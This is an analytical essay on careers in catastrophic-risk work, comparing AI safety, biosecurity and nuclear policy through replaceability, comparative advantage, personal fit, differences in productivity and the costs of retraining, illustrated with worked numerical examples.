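The answer depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work anyway. A rejected applicant has almost no effect on AI safety beyond the time reviewers spend on the application. Someone who only just gets in takes the place of the next candidate, so the field gains the difference between what the two would contribute. In MATS's summer 2026 cohort, that next candidate was probably one of the 63 people on the waiting list, and the difference was probably small. An exceptional hire may add much more. If the employer would leave the post empty rather than take the next candidate, the hire adds everything they achieve in the job.

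MATS's records are consistent with the typical extra applicant having a small effect. MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts in a row, while the number of completed applications ranged from 878 to 1,454. More applications did not visibly produce better fellows, though mentors may have raised their expectations as the fellows improved.

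The value of a hire also depends on what the displaced candidate does instead. Suppose the person hired for an AI safety job does 100 units of good in it, and the next candidate would have done 90. The gain in that post is 10. If the next candidate then does 40 units of good in biosecurity, and the person hired would otherwise have done 30 elsewhere, the total gain is 10 + 40 − 30 = 20 units. So a hire can be worthwhile even if the gap between the two candidates is small, provided the displaced candidate finds other useful work that nobody else would have done.

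The value of hiring the best candidate depends on how much better they are than the next best, and having more applicants can make that gap smaller or larger. So a hire isn't necessarily worth little just because hundreds of people applied. The table compares a post with 10 applicants to one with 670, assuming that the employer can identify the best applicant and that the average applicant would do 1 unit of good in every case.

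| How much good the applicants would do | Best of 10 | Gap to the next | Best of 670 | Gap to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 2 units, all equally likely | 1.8 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 0.003 |
| Exponential distribution (some people far above average) | 2.9 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Pareto distribution with α = 3 (a few people exceptional) | 2.0 | 0.66 | 7.9 | 2.6 |

In the first row, nobody can be more than twice as good as the average, so the best of many applicants is almost perfectly replaceable. With an exponential distribution, the expected gap between the best candidate and the runner-up equals the average, however many people apply. With the Pareto distribution, the runner-up does on average two thirds as much good as the best candidate, so the gap widens as more applicants bring in better people. The right hire can therefore matter a great deal even for a post with 670 applicants.

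Employers can't be sure of picking the best candidate. Across three MATS cohorts, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, which correspond to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. If the relation is linear, the expected gap in ratings between the two applicants who look best on paper is 28–58% of what it would be if the data predicted ratings perfectly. Scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, predicted whom MATS admitted but not how mentors later rated them.

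These figures cover only people MATS accepted, who vary less than the whole applicant pool. The application data are therefore probably better at ruling out weak candidates than the correlations suggest. But luck must play a large part among candidates near the cut-off, so one rejection is weak evidence that a person is unsuited to the work.

### Biosecurity needs people to lead projects

There is direct evidence that some biosecurity work lacks people rather than money. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* (2026), Chris Bakerlee of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team counts about 160 people worldwide who work full-time on reducing existential risk from biology. Bakerlee lists ten projects that need someone to lead them, and says the team is eager to support promising people with money, advice and introductions.

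One project is to get three more countries, with a combined population of at least 500 million, to stockpile enough protective equipment for all their critical workers for six months. Another is to test continually whether someone with bad intentions could get dangerous genetic material from companies that make DNA to order. A third is to write instructions that would let untrained people turn a bedroom into a clean room. Bakerlee's colleagues used tape and towels to cut the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold, but the aim is a tested method that cuts particles 1,000-fold. Only about ten people work full-time on preventing the creation of mirror life, so a capable newcomer could become an important voice on it in their own country within months. Bakerlee thinks most of this work needs judgement and commitment more than a biology degree.

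Most of these projects differ from ordinary vacancies because they have no employer, manager or job description, and the person who takes one on may have to start an organisation. Other openings are more conventional but just as demanding. In 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme, told 80,000 Hours that the programme wanted grantmakers who could each deploy tens of millions of dollars, and a very senior person to lead a nonprofit that would make and distribute protective equipment.

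Bakerlee and Snyder-Beattie were both recruiting, so they had reason to stress the shortage. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter about catastrophic biological risks, suggests a more ordinary job market. In July 2026 it listed about 15 kinds of post at ten organisations, including chief operating officer at the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio and operations coordinator at the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Some of the support posts might suit people early in their careers. The list does not show how long posts stay empty, but the same issue announced several new hires, including three senior ones at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, so biosecurity organisations can fill some posts, including senior ones.

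Beginners face some of the same obstacles in biosecurity as in AI safety. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, by someone who supports student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, says the field's main constraint is a shortage of people, but adds that the community is geared towards mid-career and senior professionals. After helping to launch almost three research programmes with mentors, the writer thinks the availability of mentors is the biggest limit on any such programme. Beginners can enter through fellowships on biosecurity and AI, and MATS added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026. But those who need close supervision may find it as scarce in biosecurity as in AI safety.

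Placements are scarce too. Daily Maverick (2026) describes a programme funded by the Carnegie Corporation in which more than 30 African professionals a year study how to reduce biological threats. Only five to seven of them go on to a year-long placement at organisations such as Africa CDC. More money could pay for more placements, as long as the hosts had enough staff to supervise the extra people.

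For people who could contribute in either field, the small size of the biosecurity workforce is a strong argument for choosing biosecurity. AI safety has an estimated 1,400 workers, nearly nine times Bakerlee's figure of 160 for biosecurity, so one more person adds 0.07% to the AI safety workforce and 0.6% to the biosecurity workforce. On Ord's estimates, the risk from AI is three times the risk from engineered pandemics. If the two fields are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic, an extra worker who is equally productive in both would do nearly three times as much good in biosecurity. With square-root returns, the two choices would be about equally good.

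Snyder-Beattie's own figures are less favourable to biosecurity. He puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1–3%, and argues that working on it can still make sense for someone who thinks the risk of extinction from AI is 30%. On those figures, the risk from AI is 10 to 30 times as large. If returns are logarithmic, biosecurity would have to be 1.1 to 3.4 times as tractable as AI safety for an extra worker to do as much good there. Snyder-Beattie considers biosecurity very tractable. But the headcounts may exaggerate the difference in size between the two fields, because Bakerlee counts only people focused on existential risk, and many other health workers do work that would help in a severe pandemic.

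### Nuclear work needs donors more than applicants

The clearest sign of unmet need in nuclear policy is the competition for grants from the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Only about 2.4% of applicants succeeded in its first round, less than half of MATS's acceptance rate for summer 2026. The two rates measure different things, since a grant may support a whole team and a fellowship trains one person, but the consortium easily found people who wanted to do the work.

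By Longview Philanthropy's figures, promising proposals totaling about $62.6 million went unfunded. At an assumed $150,000 per worker per year, that sum could have paid about 400 people for a year, though some of them presumably had other funding. One more applicant would mainly have competed for the $5.4 million the consortium gave out, whereas another donor could have funded work that people had already offered to do. Someone who can raise new money for the field would help for the same reason.

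Grants are a guide only to jobs outside government. Ministries, weapons laboratories and international inspectorates hire from public budgets under their own rules, and they may need staff even when independent research groups are short of money. A specialist interested in those jobs needs to check the employer's hiring plans instead.

A shortage of money can also cause a shortage of people. When MacArthur withdrew, Toma expected many experts to leave the field for good. If they include those who train beginners, new donations would not immediately restore the lost capacity. Nuclear organisations would then face the problem AI safety has now, with money to hire juniors but too few people to supervise them.

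### What this implies for a junior generalist and a senior researcher

A junior generalist can reasonably try for AI safety without making it their whole plan. The first stage of a MATS application takes one or two hours (MATS, 2026). If each application had a 5.7% chance of success and the results were independent, about 12 applications would give an even chance of at least one offer. The results are not independent, though, because the same weak point in a CV can lead to rejection every time. A finished project or a reference from a researcher whom employers trust should therefore help more than many identical applications.

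Most fellowships select for research skill, which further disadvantages generalists. The fieldbuilder who reviewed AI safety's hiring needs found that operations and fieldbuilding jobs were among the hardest to fill, although many attracted hundreds of applicants. MATS now has a track for founders and fieldbuilders, but there are still few such programmes.

If a generalist would be a marginal hire in AI safety, the field loses almost nothing when they go elsewhere, so the argument from neglectedness is strongest for them. Even a modest achievement in another field is better than narrowly beating an equally good candidate to an AI safety post, unless the rejected candidate would go on to do something just as useful. Biosecurity is a promising choice for a generalist who can run a project with little guidance. One who still needs training might do better to spend a few years in government or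 a well-run company first, since employers in both AI safety and biosecurity want that experience. In nuclear policy, it makes sense to secure a salary or a grant before committing.

The long queue of junior applicants is a poor reason for a senior researcher to leave AI safety. Most of them can't replace a senior researcher, and every good junior waiting for a supervisor makes senior researchers more valuable. In the earlier example, a sixth senior researcher added 7 units of good, while a 21st junior added none. A senior researcher adds this extra value only if they are willing to supervise and their employer has the money to hire the juniors.

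The same reasoning applies to senior people in biosecurity. MATS invites applications from people with backgrounds in biosecurity and nuclear policy, and some of them may do more good in AI safety. But when a senior biosecurity specialist moves, a field of about 160 people also loses a supervisor, and finding a replacement there may be even harder.

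## When does comparative advantage justify staying in another field?

A biosecurity specialist who would do more good in AI safety can still be right to stay in biosecurity if AI safety has few useful jobs or falling returns, and somebody else would do the AI work nearly as well. If AI safety could use everyone who wanted to join with no fall in returns, she should move.

The reasoning comes from trade theory. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the economist David Ricardo imagined that a batch of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, while a batch of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both, but the two countries together still save labour by specialising. Making one batch of each good in each country takes 390 man-years, while the same four batches take 360 if England makes all the cloth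 and Portugal all the wine. In a footnote, Ricardo applied the idea to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, but his advantage is larger in shoes (a third) than in hats (a fifth), so he should make only shoes and the other man only hats.

People choosing between causes can reason in the same way. Suppose that AI safety and biosecurity have one post each, and that Ana and Ben are the only candidates. They would do the following units of good a year:

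| Person | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ana would do 10 units of good in AI safety or 8 in biosecurity, while Ben would do 6 or 2. Ana is better at both jobs and does more good in AI safety, but the total is higher with Ana in biosecurity and Ben in AI safety (8 + 6 = 14 units) than the other way round (10 + 2 = 12). This is because putting Ana in biosecurity instead of AI safety loses 2 units, while putting Ben there loses 4.

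### When the argument fails

If AI safety could absorb both of them at constant returns, both should work there, for a total of 16 units. Ricardo likewise wrote that if capital and labour could move freely, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal, which would bring the total down to 340 man-years. His case for making cloth in England depends on people's reluctance to leave their own country or send their money abroad. Workers can move between causes, though retraining takes time, so an argument for staying has to show that AI safety is short of posts or has diminishing returns.

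Mild diminishing returns can be enough to justify staying in another field. If Ben is already in AI safety, Ana should join him only if she would add more there than the 8 units she could add in biosecurity. She would add 10 at constant returns, so a 20% fall in the marginal return makes the two choices equal. With logarithmic returns, AI safety has to grow by only 25% for the marginal return to fall that far. With η = 0.375, it has to grow by 81%.

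### Fixed posts and falling returns

Benjamin Todd gives a different example in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*. Carlie would do 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would do 1 in research and 4 in outreach. If there is one job in each field, Carlie should take outreach and Dave research, because together they would then do 8 units of good, compared with 6 if they swapped. Todd concludes that Dave's comparative advantage is in research. By Ricardo's method it is in outreach, because Dave would do 4 times as much good there as in research, and Carlie only 3.5 times as much.

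The two methods disagree because a post can't be split. When the number of posts is fixed, the best assignment depends on the absolute amount of good each person would lose by taking the other job. When a field can keep taking people but its returns fall, the choice depends instead on the ratio of a person's productivity in the two fields. Suppose a given amount of work does three times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity. Anyone at least a third as productive in AI safety as in biosecurity should then choose AI safety. If crowding reduces that multiple to 1.5, the threshold rises to two thirds, and everyone between a third and two thirds should choose biosecurity instead.

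When returns fall gradually, comparative advantage adds no further reason to stay in another field once someone has accounted for crowding in AI safety. Someone who lowers their estimate of AI safety's marginal return because the field has grown, and lowers it again because others have a comparative advantage there, counts the same crowding twice.

### Personal fit

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines personal fit as a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Multiplying personal fit by the job's average impact gives the good the person would do there. By that calculation, Ana should choose AI safety, because the result is 10 for AI safety and 8 for the alternative.

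80,000 Hours calls this her single-player advantage, meaning the best of her own options if she ignores how other people might respond. The calculation compares her with other workers but leaves out what Ben will do if she takes the AI post. Comparative advantage includes his response, so it can favour a job in which a person has worse fit. In most decisions the two methods give the same answer, so 80,000 Hours recommends starting with single-player advantage and adjusting it only as far as there is evidence about other people's options.

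### How much do people differ?

The more unequal people's output is, the more a good match between person and job can achieve. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study of leaders in several fields in which the top 10% made about half of all contributions. *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), a research review by Daniel and Todd, found that the degree of inequality varies greatly by occupation. In moderately complex jobs such as cooking, the top 1% of workers produce about 3.7% of the output. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive about 7% of the citations. Among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the value.

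Output can be this skewed when a job has many steps that must all go right. A project with 20 such steps succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable and 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable, so a slightly more careful researcher would finish more than twice as many projects.

The next table compares people at several percentiles with the median person. "Citations per paper" is the part of a scientist's citation rate that a statistical model attributes to the scientist rather than to luck. The last column is calculated from the spread in career citations, assuming that it has to be predicted with a test whose correlation with the logarithm of later performance is 0.4, about as good as the best selection tests employers use.

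| Percentile | Moderately complex jobs | Citations per paper | Career citations | Career citations, as predicted by a good test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 90th | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 99th | 1.7 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| 99.9th | 2.0 | 4.1 | 14 | 2.9 |
| 99.99th | 2.2 | 5.5 | 25 | 3.6 |

Career citations probably exaggerate how much scientists differ in what they can reliably achieve, because they include luck and because famous papers attract further citations. Citations per paper probably understate the difference, because some scientists write far more papers than others. Both columns cover only physicists who had published for at least 20 years, so they leave out everyone who gave up. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (2026), studied contests that included American academics competing for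 research grants. They warn that it is unclear when such lopsided success reflects accumulated skill and when runaway dominance.

Policy work has no measure of output comparable to citation counts. The closest evidence in Daniel and Todd is on complex professions such as law and medicine, where output varies about 1.5 times as much, relative to the average, as in moderately complex jobs. If output in these professions follows a log-normal distribution, someone at the 99th percentile produces about 2.9 times the median. This difference is large, but much smaller than the hundredfold gaps people sometimes quote for research or start-ups.

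The effect of small improvements in fit is also easy to overstate. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) suggests that in fields like research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. But in Daniel and Todd's figures for career citations, the 90th percentile is about 1.5 times the 80th, and the 95th is about twice the 80th.

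### How large a gap can fit offset?

A person does more good by staying if their advantage in fit is larger than the gap between the fields' marginal returns. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who would be average in one option and in the top 30% in another. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average, the second option can be better even when the first is almost twice as valuable in general. That assumption matches the spread in career citations, but the ratio is only about 1.6 on the narrower measure of citations per paper.

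The next table shows how exceptional someone must be in their own field to offset a given gap, assuming they would be a median performer in AI safety. It extends the log-normal curves used for the previous table, so the rarest cases are extrapolations well beyond the data, which cover roughly 2,900 physicists.

| AI safety's advantage per unit of work | Judged by career citations | Judged by citations per paper | Judged by a good test of future performance |
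|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 person in 5 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 43 |
| 10 times | 1 in 250 | 1 in 4 million | practically nobody |
| 100 times | 1 in 17 million | practically nobody | practically nobody |

Fit can therefore outweigh a twofold difference in marginal impact between fields for many people, and a tenfold difference for a few at most. If someone believes that AI safety is a hundred times better at the margin, fit alone can't justify staying in another field unless they would be close to useless in AI safety.

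People who would be below the median in AI safety need less of an advantage in their own field to justify staying. Measured by career citations, someone at the 90th percentile in biosecurity and the 10th in AI safety is nearly ten times as productive in biosecurity. But such people may be rare, because intelligence and effort help in both fields. 80,000 Hours' *Career success* describes the view that success depends mainly on general ability, so a very able person could do well in many careers. If the logarithms of productivity in the two fields have a correlation of 0.8, about one person in ten is at least twice as productive in biosecurity as in AI safety, relative to the median in each field. Only about one in 70,000 is at least ten times as productive.

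Most estimates of the gap between AI safety and biosecurity are small enough for fit to matter. On Ord's risk estimates and logarithmic returns, an equally productive worker does more good in biosecurity, so a biosecurity specialist needs no advantage in fit to justify staying. On Snyder-Beattie's estimates, the same worker does 1.1 to 3.4 times as much good in AI safety. A specialist who would be a median performer in AI safety could offset the 3.4-fold gap by being at about the 92nd percentile in biosecurity, judged by career citations. The gap between AI safety and nuclear security is less certain. If the earlier figures for an extra dollar also hold for an extra worker, then on Ord's estimates a worker does 1.7 times as much good in AI safety when only philanthropy is counted, and 22 times as much when a tenth of government spending is counted as well. Only about one person in 5,000 could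 offset the 22-fold gap, even by the most generous measure.

### Comparative advantage within a community

In 2018, 80,000 Hours set out three conditions that make comparative advantage important in a group with shared aims. The group's roles must have diminishing returns or depend on one another, people must respond to each other's choices, and members' skills must differ from those the group needs. It thought all three held, at least partly, in the effective altruism community, but it was very uncertain. It also noted that comparative advantage may matter less in large groups, where one more person hardly changes the marginal return.

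Roles that depend on one another can create a comparative advantage even without diminishing returns. Todd imagines 30 people like Carlie, who can each do 3 units of good in direct work or earn $4 to donate, and 30 like Dave, who can each do 1 unit or earn $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn money, their $60 pays for all the Carlies to do direct work, for a total of 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn money instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and the 30 Daves to do direct work, for a total of only 60. The Daves should therefore provide the money, even though each Carlie could earn twice as much. Similarly, a nuclear expert with a high salary by ordinary standards may still do more good in research if others in the community could earn more and have less to offer as researchers.

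Comparative advantage is hard to estimate because it depends on other people's abilities in every job they might take. It is easiest to estimate when two people know each other and are considering the same two roles. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a colleague called Matt each considered running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive.

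When applicants don't know the other candidates, 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer how much the applicant would achieve, how much the next-best candidate would achieve, and what that candidate would do if rejected. Applicants can also ask what yearly donation the employer would value as much as their work. Surveys of the skills a community has and lacks can also help. 80,000 Hours thought software engineering, mathematics and philosophy skills were common in the effective altruism community, but arts and humanities skills were not.

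Greg Lewis, a doctor who had researched the impact of clinical medicine for 80,000 Hours, used this reasoning to choose a field. He thought he probably had a comparative advantage in research on biological risks, because few other researchers in the community had medical training and work on pandemics needs links with public health. Lewis had already spent years training in medicine. A student deciding whether to start that training would also have to consider how many doctors might join the field by the time the student qualified.

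### Can people judge their own fit?

Evidence on hiring is a good reason to distrust anyone's view of their own fit. In a meta-analysis of selection tests reported by 80,000 Hours, structured interviews were the best method, with a correlation of 0.42 with job performance. The correlation was 0.33 for samples of the actual work and 0.19 for unstructured interviews, the method closest to gut feeling. It was only 0.07 for years of experience in the field, so a long career in nuclear policy is not in itself strong evidence that someone is good at it. One headhunting firm found that about 40% of the senior people it had placed were gone within 18 months.

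A track record is more informative than years of service, at least in science. According to Daniel and Todd, a physicist's first 20 or 50 papers predict later citations reasonably well. An established biosecurity researcher can therefore judge their fit with biosecurity much better than their fit with AI safety, where they have no record. But even a good record may depend on the surroundings. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after moving to another firm.

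The usual reply is that people should test their fit instead of guessing. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with a few hours of reading and conversations, then trying a project that takes one to four weeks, and only then committing to a placement or degree lasting two months to two years. It also suggests applying for jobs to see what employers think, and averaging the opinions of at least five experts. Suppose a nuclear specialist does 1 unit of good a year now, and in AI safety would have an 80% chance of doing 0.5 units a year and a 20% chance of doing 4. Moving without a test gives an expected 1.2 units. If a short project could first reveal which outcome would occur, the specialist would move only in the good case, and the expected value would rise to 1.6.

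### Is fit an excuse for staying comfortable?

People who like their present job have an obvious motive for deciding that it suits them, and the standard advice leaves room for that motive to affect their choice. 80,000 Hours says that once people have found some promising paths, fit is often the most important factor in choosing between them, and that it would almost never encourage someone to pursue a career they dislike. A nuclear specialist who wants to stay in the field can therefore count nuclear policy as a promising path and then choose it because of fit.

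Defenders of the advice reply that becoming excellent takes years of effort and people rarely manage it in work they dislike, so enjoyment is a legitimate part of fit. People can also be tempted to move into AI for reasons other than impact. 80,000 Hours says that it routinely sees people chase jobs for their status, and work on AI now offers plenty of status as well as high pay. The best safeguard is to put numbers on the comparison. Someone who thinks that AI safety is five times better at the margin can justify staying in another field on grounds of impact only if they have evidence, preferably from people who have hired in both fields, that they would be more than five times as productive there.

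### Who would actually take the other job?

Ana's case for staying in biosecurity depends on how likely someone like Ben is to take the AI post if she doesn't. Call this chance p, and suppose that the post otherwise stays empty. If she stays, the expected total is 8 + 6p units. If she moves, she does 10 units herself, and Ben adds an expected 2p if he would take the biosecurity post instead. In that case, staying is better only if p is above one half. If Ben would not work in biosecurity, staying is better whenever p is above one third.

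For a junior AI safety post with hundreds of applicants, p is close to 1. For a senior post that an employer would rather leave empty than fill badly, p may be well below one third, in which case Ana should probably move. How easily she could be replaced in biosecurity matters just as much. If her replacement there would do 7 units of good, moving gives a total of 17 units even if Ben does nothing useful, compared with 14 if she stays. But biosecurity is a small field, so she may be much harder to replace.

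People often judge their comparative advantage against the wrong group. 80,000 Hours warns that they compare themselves with their friends, who tend to have similar skills, and so overlook abilities that are rare in the wider community. A biosecurity researcher surrounded by biologists may not notice how few people in AI safety know any biology. The right comparison group can also include people with no interest in effective altruism. If a foreign ministry can fill an arms control post with an equally good career diplomat, little is lost when the specialist who holds it leaves.

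One manager who has hired for an effective altruism organisation thinks that considering comparative advantage misleads applicants more often than it helps them, because only the employer can see who else has applied. On this view, a specialist who is unsure should apply for the AI job, explain what they would do if they weren't hired, and ask the employer to choose someone else if the next candidate is nearly as good.

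## What does it cost a nuclear or biosecurity specialist to move into AI?

A specialist who moves into AI produces less while she retrains, and part of what she built up in her old field never carries over. Nobody has measured this loss for people leaving nuclear or biosecurity work. The closest evidence, which concerns scientists, suggests that beginners lose fairly little by changing fields, that established researchers lose a good deal, and that the loss grows with the distance between the old field and the new one. A nuclear policy analyst who starts working on AI treaties might lose a few months of output, while a virologist who retrains as a machine learning researcher might lose years.

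### What carries over

Career capital is whatever makes a person productive in a field, including skills, contacts, credentials and reputation. How much of it a nuclear or biosecurity specialist keeps after moving into AI depends on whether the new job is in policy or technical safety research.

| Career capital | In AI policy | In technical AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Useful where the fields meet, such as checking compliance with a treaty | Mostly limited to general skills such as statistics, programming and designing experiments |
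| Policy skill | Carries over almost entirely | Little direct use |
| Contacts | Officials and legislators' staff remain useful; weapons scientists and foreign arms control experts mostly do not | Few remain useful |
| Credentials | A doctorate or a senior government post still impresses employers | A doctorate shows research ability, but employers prefer work they have seen themselves |
| Security clearances | Useful for AI jobs in defence and intelligence | Useful only for classified research and testing |

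Some of a specialist's technical knowledge transfers to AI much better than the rest. A former weapons inspector knows how to check whether states that distrust each other are keeping an agreement, which a treaty limiting the training of AI models would also require, but her knowledge of uranium enrichment would be no help. A virologist can judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen, which most machine learning engineers can't do, but that skill won't help her study how the model works internally.

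Policy skill is the asset a nuclear or biosecurity specialist can most easily bring to AI. Hiring managers told MATS that AI governance is short of people who have both policy skill and government experience. Her security clearance is the asset that lapses soonest. In the United States, it becomes inactive when she leaves the work that required it, and after a gap of a few years she may need a new investigation to get it back.

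### Scientists who change subject

The largest study of researchers changing subject is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. Across millions of papers, they measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals cited in each new paper with those the same researchers had cited before. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar pattern.

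Researchers whose work is going badly may be more likely to change subject, which would exaggerate the penalty. So Hill and colleagues also looked at events that pushed or pulled people into new subjects, including the COVID-19 pandemic. Papers on COVID-19 attracted unusually many citations because interest was so high. But among those papers, the ones by researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work had much less impact than the ones by researchers who had stayed close to it.

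The pandemic is the best parallel to AI safety in this literature, since an urgent danger drew in experts from many fields at once, but the parallel is loose. Citations measure how other researchers receive a paper, and a policy memo may have none even if it changes a minister's mind. AI safety is also much younger than virology, so a newcomer has less established knowledge to catch up on.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. Of the applicants, 38.5% wanted to change subject. After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, a change of average size lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. An undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

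Students who changed subject and enrolled were also slower to finish. At any given time, they were on average 10.7% less likely to graduate than comparable students who had stayed in the same subject. For those who finish, the delay is probably months rather than years. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they published or how often others cited them. Students who changed subject were no more likely to produce exceptional work, so there is no sign that a higher chance of great success compensates for the risk of moving.

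Contacts in the new field may make the move easier. The admission penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the field they wanted to enter, though this result was statistically significant only on two secondary measures of distance, not the main one. Gautheron (2023) modelled the careers of 2,195 high-energy physicists between 2000 and 2019 and likewise found that social ties mattered more for moves between distant research areas. Physicists with diverse contacts changed their interests more, while those with powerful contacts tended to stay in the same area. A specialist considering a move could therefore start by co-writing something with an AI safety researcher while still in her old job.

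### How much money does it take to change a scientist's topic?

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, estimated how much money makes up for having to work on an unfamiliar subject. NIH, the American funder of medical research, sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, and Myers looked at who applied and how close each topic was to the applicants' earlier work. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), he estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million in return for changing 30% of their work.

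An earlier version of the research estimated that getting a scientist to change research direction by one standard deviation, which Myers called qualitatively small, would take an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). Similarity to past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile on whether a scientist applied.

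The $4 million is a research budget for a laboratory, not the salary a virologist would need to move into AI. It also reflects reluctance, which can come from taste or fear for one's reputation as well as lost productivity. Policy analysts, who have no laboratory to convert, probably need much less. As a rough guide for scientists with laboratories, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 would be enough to persuade 250 of them, at $4 million each, to redirect 30% of their work.

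Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of NIH's budget. Winners published more and moved closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. That fading matters less to a funder who expects the decisive period for AI to end within five years than to one building a permanent field. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the published version of the study, adds that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue them.

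### Changing cause without changing occupation

Labour economics suggests that a specialist loses less by moving into AI if she keeps doing the same kind of job. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that five years in an occupation are associated with 12–20% higher wages, other things being equal. After they accounted for occupational experience, time spent in an industry or with one employer made relatively little difference to wages.

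A policy analyst who moves from nuclear weapons to AI changes something like her industry but keeps her occupation, while a biologist who becomes a machine learning engineer changes both. If wages track output, a worker who loses the benefit of five years' experience produces 11–17% less at first. If she regains that benefit steadily over the next five years, she loses only three to five months of output in total.

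The estimate is probably too low for a senior specialist. It covers five years of experience in the workforce as a whole and leaves out time spent studying or looking for a job. Wages also don't reflect some of what makes a person valuable in catastrophic-risk work. A nuclear expert whom both Russian and American officials trust may earn no more than a colleague whom neither side knows.

### The break-even point

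Suppose that a switch costs s years of output and that the specialist has T useful years left. If she stays, she works T years at her old job. If she moves, she gets T − s years of full output in the new one. Moving is better if a year in the new job is worth more than

T ÷ (T − s)

times a year in the old one. An s of 1.5 could consist of six months of study and job applications, a six-month fellowship that produces nothing useful, and a year at half speed.

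| Useful years left (T) | s = 0.5 | s = 1.5 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 2.00 | never worth it |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.18 |

With 20 years left, a three-year switch is justified if the new job is at least 18% better. With five years left, the new job must be two and a half times as good. These figures apply only if the specialist eventually becomes as productive in AI as she was in her own field. If she would reach only 70% of that productivity, and the switch takes 1.5 of her remaining five years, a year of fully productive AI work must be worth about twice as much as a year in her own field (1.43 ÷ 0.7).

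Choosing T means judging how soon transformative AI will arrive. On its website, 80,000 Hours explained its turn towards AI by saying that companies might plausibly develop AGI within the next decade. The version it posted on the EA Forum in March 2025 said by 2030. Someone who takes the end of 2030 as her deadline has about four years left. If s is 1.5, she needs a job 1.6 times as good, compared with 1.23 times as good if she had eight years left.

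Most people are unsure of the date, and they should average the years of work rather than the thresholds. Suppose T is equally likely to be 3 or 20. Staying gives an average of 11.5 years of output and moving gives 10, so the threshold is 1.15. Averaging the two thresholds, 2.00 for T = 3 and 1.08 for T = 20, would give 1.54 and make moving look much worse than it is.

### Why short timelines pull in both directions

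An 18-month switch into AI takes up 7.5% of a 20-year horizon but 30% of a five-year one. Short timelines therefore increase the share of a specialist's remaining time lost to retraining, but they also make each year of AI work more valuable.

Suppose that AI safety has N workers until AGI arrives T years from now. They do N × T years of work in total. If returns are logarithmic, one more year of work adds value proportional to 1 ÷ (N × T), so halving the time left doubles the value of that extra year. Nuclear war, by contrast, could happen in any year, and a year spent preventing it does about as much good whether AGI is near or far.

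The next table assumes that a year of AI work is worth the same as a year of nuclear work if AGI is 20 years away, and that a specialist loses 1.5 years by switching.

| Years until AGI | Value of a year of AI work, compared with nuclear work | Value needed to justify moving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.08 | stay |
| 10 | 2 | 1.18 | move |
| 5 | 4 | 1.43 | move |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | move |
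| 1.5 | 13 | none is high enough | stay |

On these assumptions, the specialist should move if AGI is between about 20 months and 18 years away. The upper end of that range depends on the starting values. The model also exaggerates the gain from short timelines, because it ignores the AI safety work already done and assumes that new work can change the outcome until the day AGI arrives. Companies and governments may settle the important decisions well before then, which would leave a newcomer less time than the model assumes. AI systems may also soon do some of the technical work she is training for, so her new skills could lose value just as she finishes retraining.

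A nuclear specialist who expects AGI by 2030 can stay in her field and switch from working towards a treaty for the 2040s to working on crisis hotlines or the use of AI in nuclear command systems. This requires little retraining and produces results sooner.

### What the old field loses

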